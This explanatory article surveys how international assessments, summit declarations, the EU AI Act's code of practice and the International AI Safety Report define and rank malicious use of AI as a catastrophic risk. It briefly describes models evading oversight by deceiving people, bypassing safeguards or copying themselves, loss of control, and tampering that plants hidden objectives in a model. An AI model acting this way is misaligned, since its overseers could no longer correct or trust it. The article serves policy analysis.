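# Malicious use of AI as a catastrophic risk: how international assessments define, rank and support it

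## What is being assessed: malicious use, catastrophe and existential risk

Malicious use of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person, group or state to cause harm. Many sources call it "misuse". Examples include a scammer cloning a relative's voice, a government flooding a rival's election with false news, a hacker having a language model write attack code and, at the most serious end, someone seeking help with a pathogen. Governments, United Nations bodies, scientific panels and business organisations now publish assessments of these dangers, some of which are catastrophic in scale.

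The assessments disagree about which danger comes first. Experts surveyed for the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranked misinformation and disinformation second among global risks over the next two years, behind economic confrontation between states. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review advised by experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, describes manipulation by AI as documented but not yet widespread. It uses its gravest language for biological weapons and loss of control. It reports that several AI companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. The report mentions extinction when discussing loss of control, a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining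 it is hard or impossible.

Some of this is disagreement about facts, but much of it arises because people were using the same words to answer different questions.

### Malicious use, malfunction and structure

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) was an early attempt to map the whole field. It had 26 authors and grew out of a workshop at the University of Oxford in February 2017. The paper defines malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of a person, a group or a society. It judges harm from the victim's side, so an attacker who believes in his cause still counts. It sorts attacks by the kind of security they threaten. Attacks on digital security include hacking and online deception. Attacks on physical security turn drones, robots and vehicles into weapons. Attacks on political security include propaganda,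 faked video and a state's mass surveillance of its own citizens.

Brundage and colleagues argued that AI matters here mostly because it lowers the cost of attacks. An ordinary phishing email goes to thousands of people and fools very few of them. In spear phishing, the attacker studies one victim and poses as a friend or colleague, which works much better but takes too much skilled labour to do in bulk. If AI automates the research and writing, that trade-off weakens. More people can mount the attack, each of them can do it more often, and more targets become worth the effort. They expected the same of most attacks that need human labour. They also expected some new attacks, such as a drone swarm too large for any human team to steer, and attacks that exploit the weaknesses of AI systems themselves.

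*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* leaves unintended harm to the separate field of AI safety. It also excludes indirect harm, such as mass unemployment, and harm that arises from interactions between people who mean no harm, such as rival groups cutting corners on safety to stay ahead or a conflict escalating because autonomous weapons act too fast. It describes these threats as real and urgent but outside its scope.

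A year later, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, described the split between misuse and accidents as already a prevailing approach and criticized it for much the same problems. Their "misuse" is a little broader than malicious use because it covers any unethical use of AI, with malice as the clearest case. They use "accident" for harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways. Later assessments usually call this malfunction, meaning harm from an AI system that fails, or acts against its operator's intent, without anyone intending the harm.

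Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that the categories of misuse and accident both cover only the last step in the causal chain, where someone misuses a system or the system fails. They proposed a structural perspective instead, examining how a technology changes the incentives of everyone around it. Their historical example is the railways of 1914. According to one prominent but still debated account, interlocking timetables forced European states into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped to start and widen the First World War, although the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. The AI counterpart concerns nuclear deterrence. If better data analysis let one state track another's missiles and submarines, the second state could no longer count on being able to strike back, and would have a reason to escalate early in a crisis. AI would then have raised the risk of nuclear war even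 if no AI system took part in the fighting.

One test is whether the harm would probably have been avoided if one person had behaved differently. If so, the case belongs with malicious use or malfunction, and the remedy is to stop the attacker or improve the engineering. Otherwise, the harm is structural. Real cases seldom fit one category neatly. After an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake for fear that jerky stops would make the car look worse than its competitors. The crash looked like a malfunction, but commercial pressure had led to it.

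In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues also use three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks are broad harms from deploying AI across a whole society. The report's two examples, disrupted labour markets and weakened human autonomy, cover only part of what Zwetsloot and Dafoe had in mind. The European Union's AI Act instead uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might therefore pose a systemic risk under the Act and a risk from malicious use in the report, without any disagreement about the model itself.

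The categories overlap in other places too, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. They class loss of control as a malfunction, but note that a person could deliberately design or instruct a system to escape control. Negligence is also hard to classify. One commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, took its point to be that much of the danger may come from events that are negligent but unintended, which fall between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX disasters accidents and still blame Boeing. That seems right about ordinary speech, but it leaves open how an assessor should classify a case in which a company ignores warnings and releases a dangerous model that a criminal then uses.

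### Catastrophic and existential

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm, such as mass death or the collapse of critical services. There is no agreed threshold for how large the harm must be. Some bodies set their own, in deaths or money, and others leave readers to judge.

Existential risk has a more exact definition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed one in *Existential Risks* (2002), and in *Existential Risk* (2013) he described two outcomes that make a risk existential: intelligent life from Earth could die out prematurely, or its chances of a good future could suffer "permanent and drastic destruction". Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out at some point whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so extinction counts as an existential catastrophe only if it is premature.

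A pandemic that killed 1% of humanity would be a catastrophe, but not necessarily an existential one. With a world population of roughly 8 billion, it would kill 80 million people and leave more than 7.9 billion alive, along with most of their cities, farms, universities and governments. The Black Death may have killed a tenth of everyone then living, and humanity recovered. Bostrom called such disasters "endurable", and added that the label does not make them acceptable or minor. A pandemic of this size could still turn out to be existential if it set off something worse, such as a collapse from which nobody recovered, but showing that it would do so requires an argument beyond the death toll.

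An existential catastrophe does not have to kill everyone. One of Bostrom's examples of an endurable horror is a Nazi-style Reich that lasts ten years. If it were permanent and inescapable, it would meet the second half of his definition even if billions of people went on living under it. An official document that calls AI-assisted biological weapons catastrophic therefore does not by itself classify them as an existential risk, and arguments that malicious use could lead to extinction need extra premises.

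### The technical vocabulary

The *International AI Safety Report* covers only general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do a wide variety of tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Brundage and colleagues, writing earlier, cover AI more broadly, so a drone with purpose-built targeting software is within their scope but largely outside that of the *International AI Safety Report*.

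Dual use means that the same knowledge or tool can be used for good or harm. A program that searches software for flaws helps engineers fix them, but it also helps thieves break in. Brundage and colleagues note that a drone that delivers parcels need not differ much from one that delivers explosives. Banning a dangerous capability therefore usually means losing some beneficial uses too.

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, including its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Such models are useful to researchers and poorer institutions. But the developer cannot recall them or see what people do with them, and users can remove their safeguards more easily than those of a model that stays on a company's servers.

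CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and refers to weapons or materials that could cause mass harm. The abbreviation is convenient but a little misleading, because evidence about one of the four is weak evidence about the others.

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with a stated baseline, usually internet access alone. If 10 of 100 novices complete a laboratory task using the internet, and 15 of another 100 complete it using the internet and an AI model, the uplift is five percentage points, or a 50% relative increase. Neither figure shows how many people would want to build a weapon, or whether the task was the hard part of building one. A model's high score on a written virology test isn't uplift, because the test measures the model alone, without a person using it or a baseline for comparison.

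### Four kinds of assessment

A scientific synthesis gathers published research and assesses how far it supports a claim. Its strength is distinguishing documented harms from conjectured ones, but it is limited by the available research and can become outdated quickly. Bengio and colleagues drew on work published before December 2025, and AI capabilities change within months. They describe their evidence as uneven, with solid observations for AI-generated media and cyberattacks, and laboratory studies, modelling and theory for dangers that depend on future systems.

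A survey of expert opinion shows what a particular group believed on a particular date. The World Economic Forum surveyed over 1,300 experts. Their answers are good evidence of what worries well-informed people and may be an early sign of trouble, but they are much weaker evidence that the trouble will come. If most of the respondents read the same newspapers, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had formed their views independently.

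At the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, governments signed a political declaration that named misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity among the risks of the most advanced AI. The agreement is diplomatically important because some of these governments rarely agree. But every signatory had to accept the wording, so a risk may have been left out because one delegation objected, or included because none did.

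A legal list, of which the EU's AI Act is the chief example, sets out which risks or systems carry legal duties. It can show what a company must do and whom those duties protect. It does not show how strong the evidence for a risk is, because legislators may list a risk either on good evidence or because the potential harm seemed bad enough to act without it.

### Stated and unstated rankings

A ranking is explicit when it gives each risk a numbered position, but even then the order depends on the question asked. The World Economic Forum's respondents ranked disinformation second over a two-year period but fifth for 2026 alone.

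Most official documents on AI do not rank risks explicitly, so readers infer a ranking from the order of the topics, the space each one gets, the force of the wording or the duties attached. Such implicit rankings are easy to get wrong because the cues can conflict. The *International AI Safety Report*, for example, gives malicious use the most space, with 26 pages against 13 for malfunctions and 12 for systemic risks, but its wording describes the worst outcomes for loss of control. Within malicious use, the order of topics would put fraud and other crime with AI-generated content first and biological and chemical weapons last of four. Bengio and colleagues warn that a risk's inclusion implies neither that it is likely nor that it is severe.

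They define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Strength of evidence is a separate measure of how well those two estimates are supported, and it can be weak for a severe harm or strong for a modest one. As an invented example, suppose an assessor scores three harms over the next ten years on probability, severity and strength of evidence, each from 1 (lowest) to 10 (highest).

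| Harm | Likelihood | Severity | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave of voice-cloning fraud | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts hospitals | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| AI-assisted release of an engineered pathogen | 1 | 10 | 3 |

In this invented example, the ranking of the three harms depends on the scale used. Fraud is the most likely, followed by the hospital attack and then the pathogen, while the order for severity is the reverse. The evidence is strongest for the hospital attack, because investigators can study the intruders' traces, while many fraud victims are too embarrassed to report the crime.

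Multiplying likelihood by severity on a ten-point scale understates the differences between these risks. With the scores above, the hospital attack ranks first at 30, ahead of fraud at 18 and the pathogen at 10. Expected deaths can give a different order. If the hospital attack has an even chance of happening and would kill 200 people, the expected toll is 100 deaths. If the pathogen has a one in a thousand chance of killing 1% of humanity, or 80 million people, the expected toll is 80,000, which is 800 times as many. If its chance is one in a million, the figure drops to 80, just below the hospital attack. The order therefore depends on whether the pathogen's probability is nearer a thousandth or a millionth, and the assessor has weaker evidence for that probability than for any other number in the calculation.

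## Lists agreed by governments: the AI summits and the EU's rules

When governments agree on a list of AI risks, they negotiate the wording but seldom attach a probability or a death toll to any item. The wording matters because legislators and companies reuse it. A phrase that diplomats agreed on in November 2023 appeared in an EU statute the following year, and a code written under that statute now lists the dangers developers should test for before they sell a model in Europe.

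### Bletchley Park

Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union adopted *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The declaration says that the most capable AI models could create substantial risks through "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment here means the match between what a system does and what people want from it. The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about systems that might amplify disinformation. They also warned of the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

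That lists malicious use and loss of control together without ranking them. The signatories said that catastrophic harm was possible, but not how large a harm would count or how likely they thought it was. They named no weapon, and "biotechnology" could mean an engineered pathogen or an accident in a laboratory that relies on AI. They did not mention extinction, fraud or nuclear weapons anywhere. They also mentioned deceptive content in an earlier paragraph, near privacy and bias, where they referred to "unforeseen risks" from it. "Unforeseen" was an odd word to use in 2023, because *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had listed faked video among its threats five years earlier.

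The agreement created no legal duties. The governments agreed to write policies suited to their own laws and to study the risks together, an effort that produced the *International AI Safety Report*. They said that developers of the most powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged those developers to be open about their plans.

### Seoul

Six months later, ministers were more specific. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024) refers to "severe" rather than catastrophic risks and describes two ways a model could create them. It could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, bypassing its safeguards or copying itself without permission.

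The list had become more precise and much shorter. It no longer included cyberattacks or disinformation, and it mentioned manipulation only as something a model might do to escape oversight. It also left out state weapons programmes and nuclear and radiological weapons. The ministers gave no reason for these choices. One likely explanation is that they stayed close to existing law. The same paragraph cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state actors. Repeating that terrorists should not have chemical weapons places no new limits on governments, whereas many governments run cyber operations of their own. This does not explain why nuclear weapons were left out, since Resolution 1540 covers them too.

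The word "meaningfully" brings the ministers' test close to a test of uplift, because a model that recites what is already in a library hardly gives a terrorist meaningful help. The ministers left open how much help would be enough, but they planned to identify thresholds at which a risk would become severe if nobody reduced it, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. In a press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), the UK government presented this plan as the conclusion of the summit, with help in building biological and chemical weapons as its example. Twenty-seven countries and the EU joined the statement, but China, which had joined the one at Bletchley, did not.

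Sixteen companies had promised more a day earlier. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, announced at the AI Seoul Summit (2024), each agreed to publish a safety framework before the French summit. Under the commitments, a company assesses the risks of its model, including foreseeable misuse. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced, and explains how it will keep the risk below them. It also states in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. If no safeguard can reduce the risk enough, it will not develop or deploy the model. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai.

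The commitments don't name any weapon or other specific harm. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government, so two companies could both keep the commitments and stop at quite different points. The main formal constraint is that it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

People could welcome the text whether they were thinking about the severity of risks or their likelihood, as the reactions in the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), show. Beth Barnes, who heads METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was excited to see so many parties agree to set "red lines" beyond which AI development would be unacceptably dangerous to public safety. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the signatory Cohere, wanted effort to go to the risks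 most likely to cause problems, and gave disinformation, data security and bias as examples of the most pressing concerns.

By March 2025, a month after the deadline, 20 companies had made the commitments and 12 had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Ten of those 12 were among the original 16 signatories. The other six original signatories, missing from METR's list, were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported a significant increase in Chinese signatories just before the Paris summit. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, had welcomed the commitments made in Seoul but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

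### Paris and New Delhi

The declaration from the Paris summit in February 2025 called for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, wider access to the technology and less concentrated markets, The Brussels Times reported in *Paris Summit* (2025). It also led to an observatory for AI's energy use. The priorities that The Brussels Times described do not include malicious use or the thresholds that ministers had hoped to have ready. Fifty-eight countries signed at first, including China, France and India. The United States did not sign, and neither did the United Kingdom, which had hosted the first summit.

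The declaration of the AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi a year later (2026), no longer mentions malicious use. It has seven pillars, including skills, science, energy efficiency and wider access to AI resources. The words "risk", "safety" and "misuse" do not appear in it, and it mentions neither weapons nor disinformation. The nearest passage is a short section on secure and trusted AI, in which the participants say that understanding "the potential security aspects remains important". They also recognise the value of voluntary measures led by industry, and the word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the declaration.

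Far more governments signed this text than the one at Bletchley. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 countries and international organisations when the declaration came out, and India's official list now has 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia are on it.

Part of the change comes from who was hosting and what they wanted. Fortune reported that many people hoped New Delhi would help middle powers shape the technology and keep its benefits from going mostly to a handful of American and Chinese companies. Getting access to AI at all may be the more urgent problem for a government with few data centres of its own. The Bletchley signatories had already written about development and the digital divide, and Seoul's ministers had put innovation and inclusivity beside safety,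 but the safety part later shrank. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes New Delhi as a shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits. "Theoretical" is an unfair description of at least some of the older list, since the *International AI Safety Report* had solid observations of AI in cyberattacks.

The larger group probably mattered too. Russia and Ukraine both endorsed the New Delhi text, as did Iran and Israel. All four can support cheaper access to AI, but it is much harder to imagine them agreeing on which uses of it are malicious. The larger group cannot be the whole explanation, though, because China and the United States accepted the words "intentional misuse" in 2023 and could presumably have done so again.

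None of this shows that governments had come to see malicious use as less dangerous. The EU endorsed the New Delhi declaration seven months after it received a finished code under which AI companies should check their models for risks involving weapons, cyberattacks and mass manipulation.

### What the EU counts as systemic

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a rough proxy for being among the most capable. Article 3(65) then defines the risk itself, and the definition has several parts:

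- The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale "across the value chain", from the developer to the businesses that build on the model and their customers.

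Whether a risk counts as systemic does not depend on intent. If a leading model made it possible to release a pathogen, the risk would be systemic whether the person releasing it was a terrorist or a careless student. The definition also sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage.

Recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, gives as examples major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, and illegal, false or discriminatory content. It then lists risks that "international approaches" have identified, repeating almost word for word the Bletchley phrase about intentional misuse and unintended issues of control. The same passage covers CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves, harmful bias and disinformation. The recital's list is much longer than Seoul's, and the Act does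 not specify which items a company should take most seriously.

That job was left to a code of practice, drafted by independent experts whom the European Commission appointed. They finished the text after nine months, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, specify four systemic risks that every signatory has to assess. The first is that a model enables CBRN attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier for malicious actors to obtain or use such weapons. The second is loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The third is cyber offence, which covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure. The fourth is harmful manipulation, the "strategic distortion"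 of what people do or believe, whether the targets are whole populations or a few people making important decisions.

| Harm | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | EU Code, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | "Biotechnology" | Weapons, non-state actors only | Specified risk | Absent |
| Chemical | Absent | Weapons, non-state actors only | Specified risk | Absent |
| Nuclear and radiological | Absent | Absent | Specified risk | Absent |
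| Cyberattacks | "Cybersecurity" | Absent | Specified risk if large-scale and sophisticated | Only "security in AI systems" |
| Disinformation | AI may amplify it | Absent | Specified only as large-scale or high-stakes manipulation | Absent |
| Fraud | Absent | Absent | Not named | Absent |
| Loss of control | Named | Named | Specified risk | Absent |

Samwald and colleagues explain in general terms how they chose the four risks. They started from the kinds of harm in the Act's definition, and considered international approaches and what systemic risks are like. Besides the tests in the definition, they looked for risks that grow with a model's capabilities or reach, strike faster than defences can respond, set off further disasters, are hard to reverse, or let a few people do disproportionate harm. The appendix that contains the four does not show how each one did against these criteria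 or which criteria the rejected candidates failed to meet, though it is easy to see how an engineered pathogen fits.

The similarity between the EU's list and the scientific literature is also weaker confirmation than it seems. Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired the Code's working group on technical mitigation. The drafters also had to consider international approaches, so some agreement with earlier lists was to be expected.

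### What a provider must do

Every signatory's list automatically includes the four specified risks. To identify any others, the provider first compiles the risks that its model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It takes into account past incidents, what it knows about similar models and any information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It then examines the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic.

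Suppose a company wants to release a new model, and biological weapons are already on its list. It writes scenarios, perhaps one in which a man with a grudge and an unfinished biology degree asks the model to make up for the skills he lacks. It gathers evidence that does not depend on the model, such as incident records and interviews with experts. Then it tests the model, possibly with an uplift study. The testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario, and they need access to a version with as few safeguards as possible. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 working days for most such tests. In most cases, qualified outside evaluators have to test the model too.

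The company next estimates the probability and severity of the harm. It can use numbers or a matrix with ratings such as "unlikely" and "high impact". It then compares its findings with the risk tiers in its safety framework. A tier is a measurable level of capability, such as the ability to guide a novice through a procedure that normally takes a trained technician. The company must have defined at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something or users find a way round the safeguards.

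If the risk is acceptable, the company may go ahead. Otherwise it has to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards such as filters or access for vetted users only, and assess the risks again. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report that justifies the decision and lists the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. After release, it keeps monitoring how people use the model.

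This procedure resembles the one from Seoul, except that a regulator now reads the companies' documents. Each company proposes its own risk tiers and has to defend them, as the Code does not fix the level of danger at which a company must stop. Samwald and colleagues are more precise about the attackers against whom a company must protect an unreleased model. These include a group roughly equal to ten experienced professionals, with several months to work and a budget of up to €1 million. The duty ends once the company publishes the model's weights, since anyone can then download them.

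Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must comply with the Act in some other way, and signing is not conclusive proof of compliance. Under the Act as adopted, the duties on providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. It could then demand information from a provider, evaluate a model itself, and request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It could also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

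### Where disinformation and fraud fall

The four specified risks cover only some disinformation. Using a model to hold thousands of personal conversations with voters who don't know they are talking to a machine is close to the Code's description of harmful manipulation, while one person posting a fake photograph of a politician is not. How well AI persuades people is disputed, but the drafters did not need to settle this because their test concerns a model that would significantly enhance the ability to persuade or deceive.

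The Code still covers false content outside the manipulation category. It is one of the examples that providers must draw on when they compile their longer list of risks, along with illegal content and risks to democratic processes. The provider then decides whether the risk is systemic for its model. If so, it must analyse the risk in the same way as the four specified risks, with one exception. The four must have measurable tiers, but a provider may use different criteria for other risks if tiers are unsuitable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly says that providers always assess the four and are expected to identify further risks themselves.

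Fraud does not appear by name in the Code's lists, although a provider could consider it under illegal content or economic security. If a gang clones a grandson's voice with a small, old program, the fraud will probably fail the first test in the Act, because the danger is not specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It would then be a case for the police rather than the AI Office, even though the victims lose just as much money. But if a leading model telephoned 100,000 pensioners at once and adapted its story to each of them, that might count as deception of a large population, and so as harmful manipulation. A provider could argue that "strategic distortion" was meant for politics, and the text allows either reading.

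### Objections to the EU's selection

The choice of risks was disputed well before the Code was final. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* required companies to assess a short list of selected risks and put risks to fundamental rights in a separate appendix for potential consideration. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, pointed out that the Act includes fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk, and discrimination and privacy in recital 110. None of these was on the selected list. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which had taken part in the drafting, complained that the requirements were moving "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act".

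In its *EU AI Act* comments on the third draft, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, praised the plan to update the Code regularly, because companies could then concentrate on immediate concerns instead of guessing what the technology would look like years later. It still objected to the selected risks, as it had since the first draft.

Critics also made the legal argument that the drafters had conflated two steps of the Act. The Act uses a model's capabilities or reach to decide whether the model belongs in the regulated group. Once it does, on the critics' reading, the provider must deal with all the risks the model poses to health, safety, rights or society, including those a weaker model would also pose. The drafters had used capability a second time, to decide which risks count. The argument has some merit, since the legislators would hardly have mentioned discrimination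 in recital 110 if they had wanted companies to ignore it. But Article 3(65) says that a systemic risk is "specific to" high-impact capabilities, and an employer can discriminate against job applicants with an ordinary model. A strict reading of the same words could also exclude harmful manipulation, because weak models can write propaganda too.

The drafters gave their reasons mostly in the drafts. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they said they were drawing on the evolving research literature, on international approaches, as the Act requires, and on existing EU codes such as the one on disinformation. The final Code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that cannot yet be fully assessed from the available data. This principle can justify including dangers such as loss of control on incomplete evidence, but it does less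 to explain why discrimination was left off, since its harm is easier to observe.

The drafters made a partial concession on fundamental rights. The final version moves them out of the optional appendix and into the process that every signatory must follow to look for further risks. But the drafters did not add a separate item on fundamental rights to the four listed risks, which mention rights only as something that manipulation could undermine. A provider can therefore consider discrimination, conclude that it is not a systemic risk of its model and stop there. It must still describe how it searched for such risks in its report to the AI Office, so officials have an account they can question.

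## The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report*, which the governments at Bletchley Park initiated, reviews published research on general-purpose AI to examine how much evidence there is for its dangers. Governments at Bletchley and Seoul did not have to show that anyone had measured the dangers they listed. The report recommends no policies, and Yoshua Bengio has chaired it from the start. An interim version, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), came out in May 2024. The first full edition, Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025, and the second in February 2026. The team also published short updates on 15 October and 25 November 2025 because the field was changing too quickly for one report a year, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update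 of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

### Who writes it and who can object

More than 30 people, led by Bengio, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, wrote the 2026 edition. They sent early drafts to specialists in each subject. A full draft then went to senior academic advisers, reviewers from companies and civil society, and an Expert Advisory Panel with members nominated by governments. The writers considered the comments and used them "where appropriate". Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the text.

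Each participating country nominates one panel member, as do the UN, the EU and the OECD. The nominees need not be diplomats; Australia chose Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*. Panel members give only technical feedback, such as pointing out that the writers have misread a study. They have no veto and do not endorse any policy.

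*Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), from Mila, the Quebec institute where Bengio works, describes the first edition as inspired by the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The resemblance is partial, because governments approve the climate panel's summaries for policymakers line by line, while Bengio's writers have full discretion. They can therefore publish findings that a government dislikes, but that government can say it never agreed to them.

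Publicity for the report has sometimes been unclear about who backs it. The press release for the November 2025 update described the report as "backed by over 30 countries and international organisations". PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) was more careful, describing the second edition as backed by a panel with nominees from those countries and organisations.

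The United States, Russia and Iran are missing from the panel list in the second edition, although Russia and Iran endorsed the New Delhi declaration the same month. The list begins with "including", so it could be incomplete, but it names 29 countries, the same number that Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) give in a notice on Bengio's website, also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Three months earlier, Bengio (2025) had counted 30 in *Second Key Update*.

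Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the second edition. It is unclear whether Washington objected to the content or to international projects of this kind. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives some support to the second explanation. It reports that the United States opposed "any and all" multilateral AI governance at a UN Security Council debate. However, the report is a literature review that makes no recommendations, which is a mild form of governance, and nobody has shown that this opposition was the reason for the US decision.

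American researchers continued to work on the report despite the American withdrawal. Seven of the 24 members of the writing group and two of the four core writers work at American universities, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the draft. The withdrawal therefore probably reduced the report's political weight more than its expertise.

The report's authorship raises two other objections. The first is that Bengio, who has warned publicly that AI could threaten humanity's existence, has the final say over a document that advises governments on how seriously to take such warnings. The text is a fair reply to this, since it cites both experts who find human extinction through loss of control plausible and experts who find it implausible. A disclaimer adds that the report does not necessarily represent the chair's views. The second objection is that AI companies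 review a text about the dangers of their own products and supply much of its evidence. This is harder to answer, because only the companies have the data on some questions.

### What the second edition dropped

The second edition has a narrower scope than the first. The comparison below draws on the second edition's account of the change and on *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (Ali, 2025), which lists some of the risks in the first.

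| Subject | First edition, January 2025 | Second edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Included, as manipulation of public opinion | Second of four topics under malicious use |
| Biological and chemical attacks | Included | Last of four topics under malicious use |
| Bias | Included | Dropped |
| Privacy | Included | Dropped |
| Copyright | Included | Dropped |
| Environmental harm | Included | Dropped |

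Bengio and colleagues limited the second edition to "emerging risks", which they defined as risks that arise at the frontier of general-purpose AI capabilities. They argued that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high. They also wanted to complement other work on AI's broader social effects, including that of the UN's new scientific panel.

None of the four dropped subjects is mainly about malicious use, so removing them makes malicious use look more important even if nobody's view of the danger has changed. Malicious use now fills 26 of the 51 pages in the three sections on risk, or 51%. If the four subjects had stayed, at an assumed five pages each, its share would have been 37%. It also accounts for four of the eight topics, but would have accounted for four of 12 had the others stayed.

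The new definition does not fit some of the remaining risks well. Making a fake nude picture of a colleague does not require the most advanced model, and Bengio and colleagues note that many of the tools are free or cheap and require no technical skill. Bias is excluded, even though it can occur in the most advanced models too. The best defence of the selection is that fakes have become more convincing as models have improved. In one study they cite, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. Greater realism is a good reason to keep voice-cloning fraud, which works only if the victim is fooled, but a weaker reason to keep sexual images, which can do harm even when everyone knows they are fake.

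In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview for the launch of the second edition, Bengio worries that companies could use AI to create or preserve monopolies and that politicians could use it to tighten their hold on power. He thinks the media and the public pay too little attention to these harms. The Indian technology minister's foreword lists concentration of power among the subjects that the second edition reviews, but the report has no separate section on it. In a box in the section on cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues discuss one part of the subject, tampering, in which someone interferes with a model's training to give it a hidden objective. If the model later became very capable and widely used, a small group could gain covert influence over what it did. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but they disagree about whether ordinary security would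 prevent tampering in practice.

The report also has no section on governments using AI to watch their own citizens, which *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* treated as a main threat in 2018. The restriction to general-purpose AI may partly explain this omission, because surveillance often depends on specialised systems such as face recognition.

### The eight topics

The first of the four topics under malicious use is criminal content, which covers fraud, blackmail, defamation, bullying and sexual images made without consent. In these cases, fake material usually harms a particular person.

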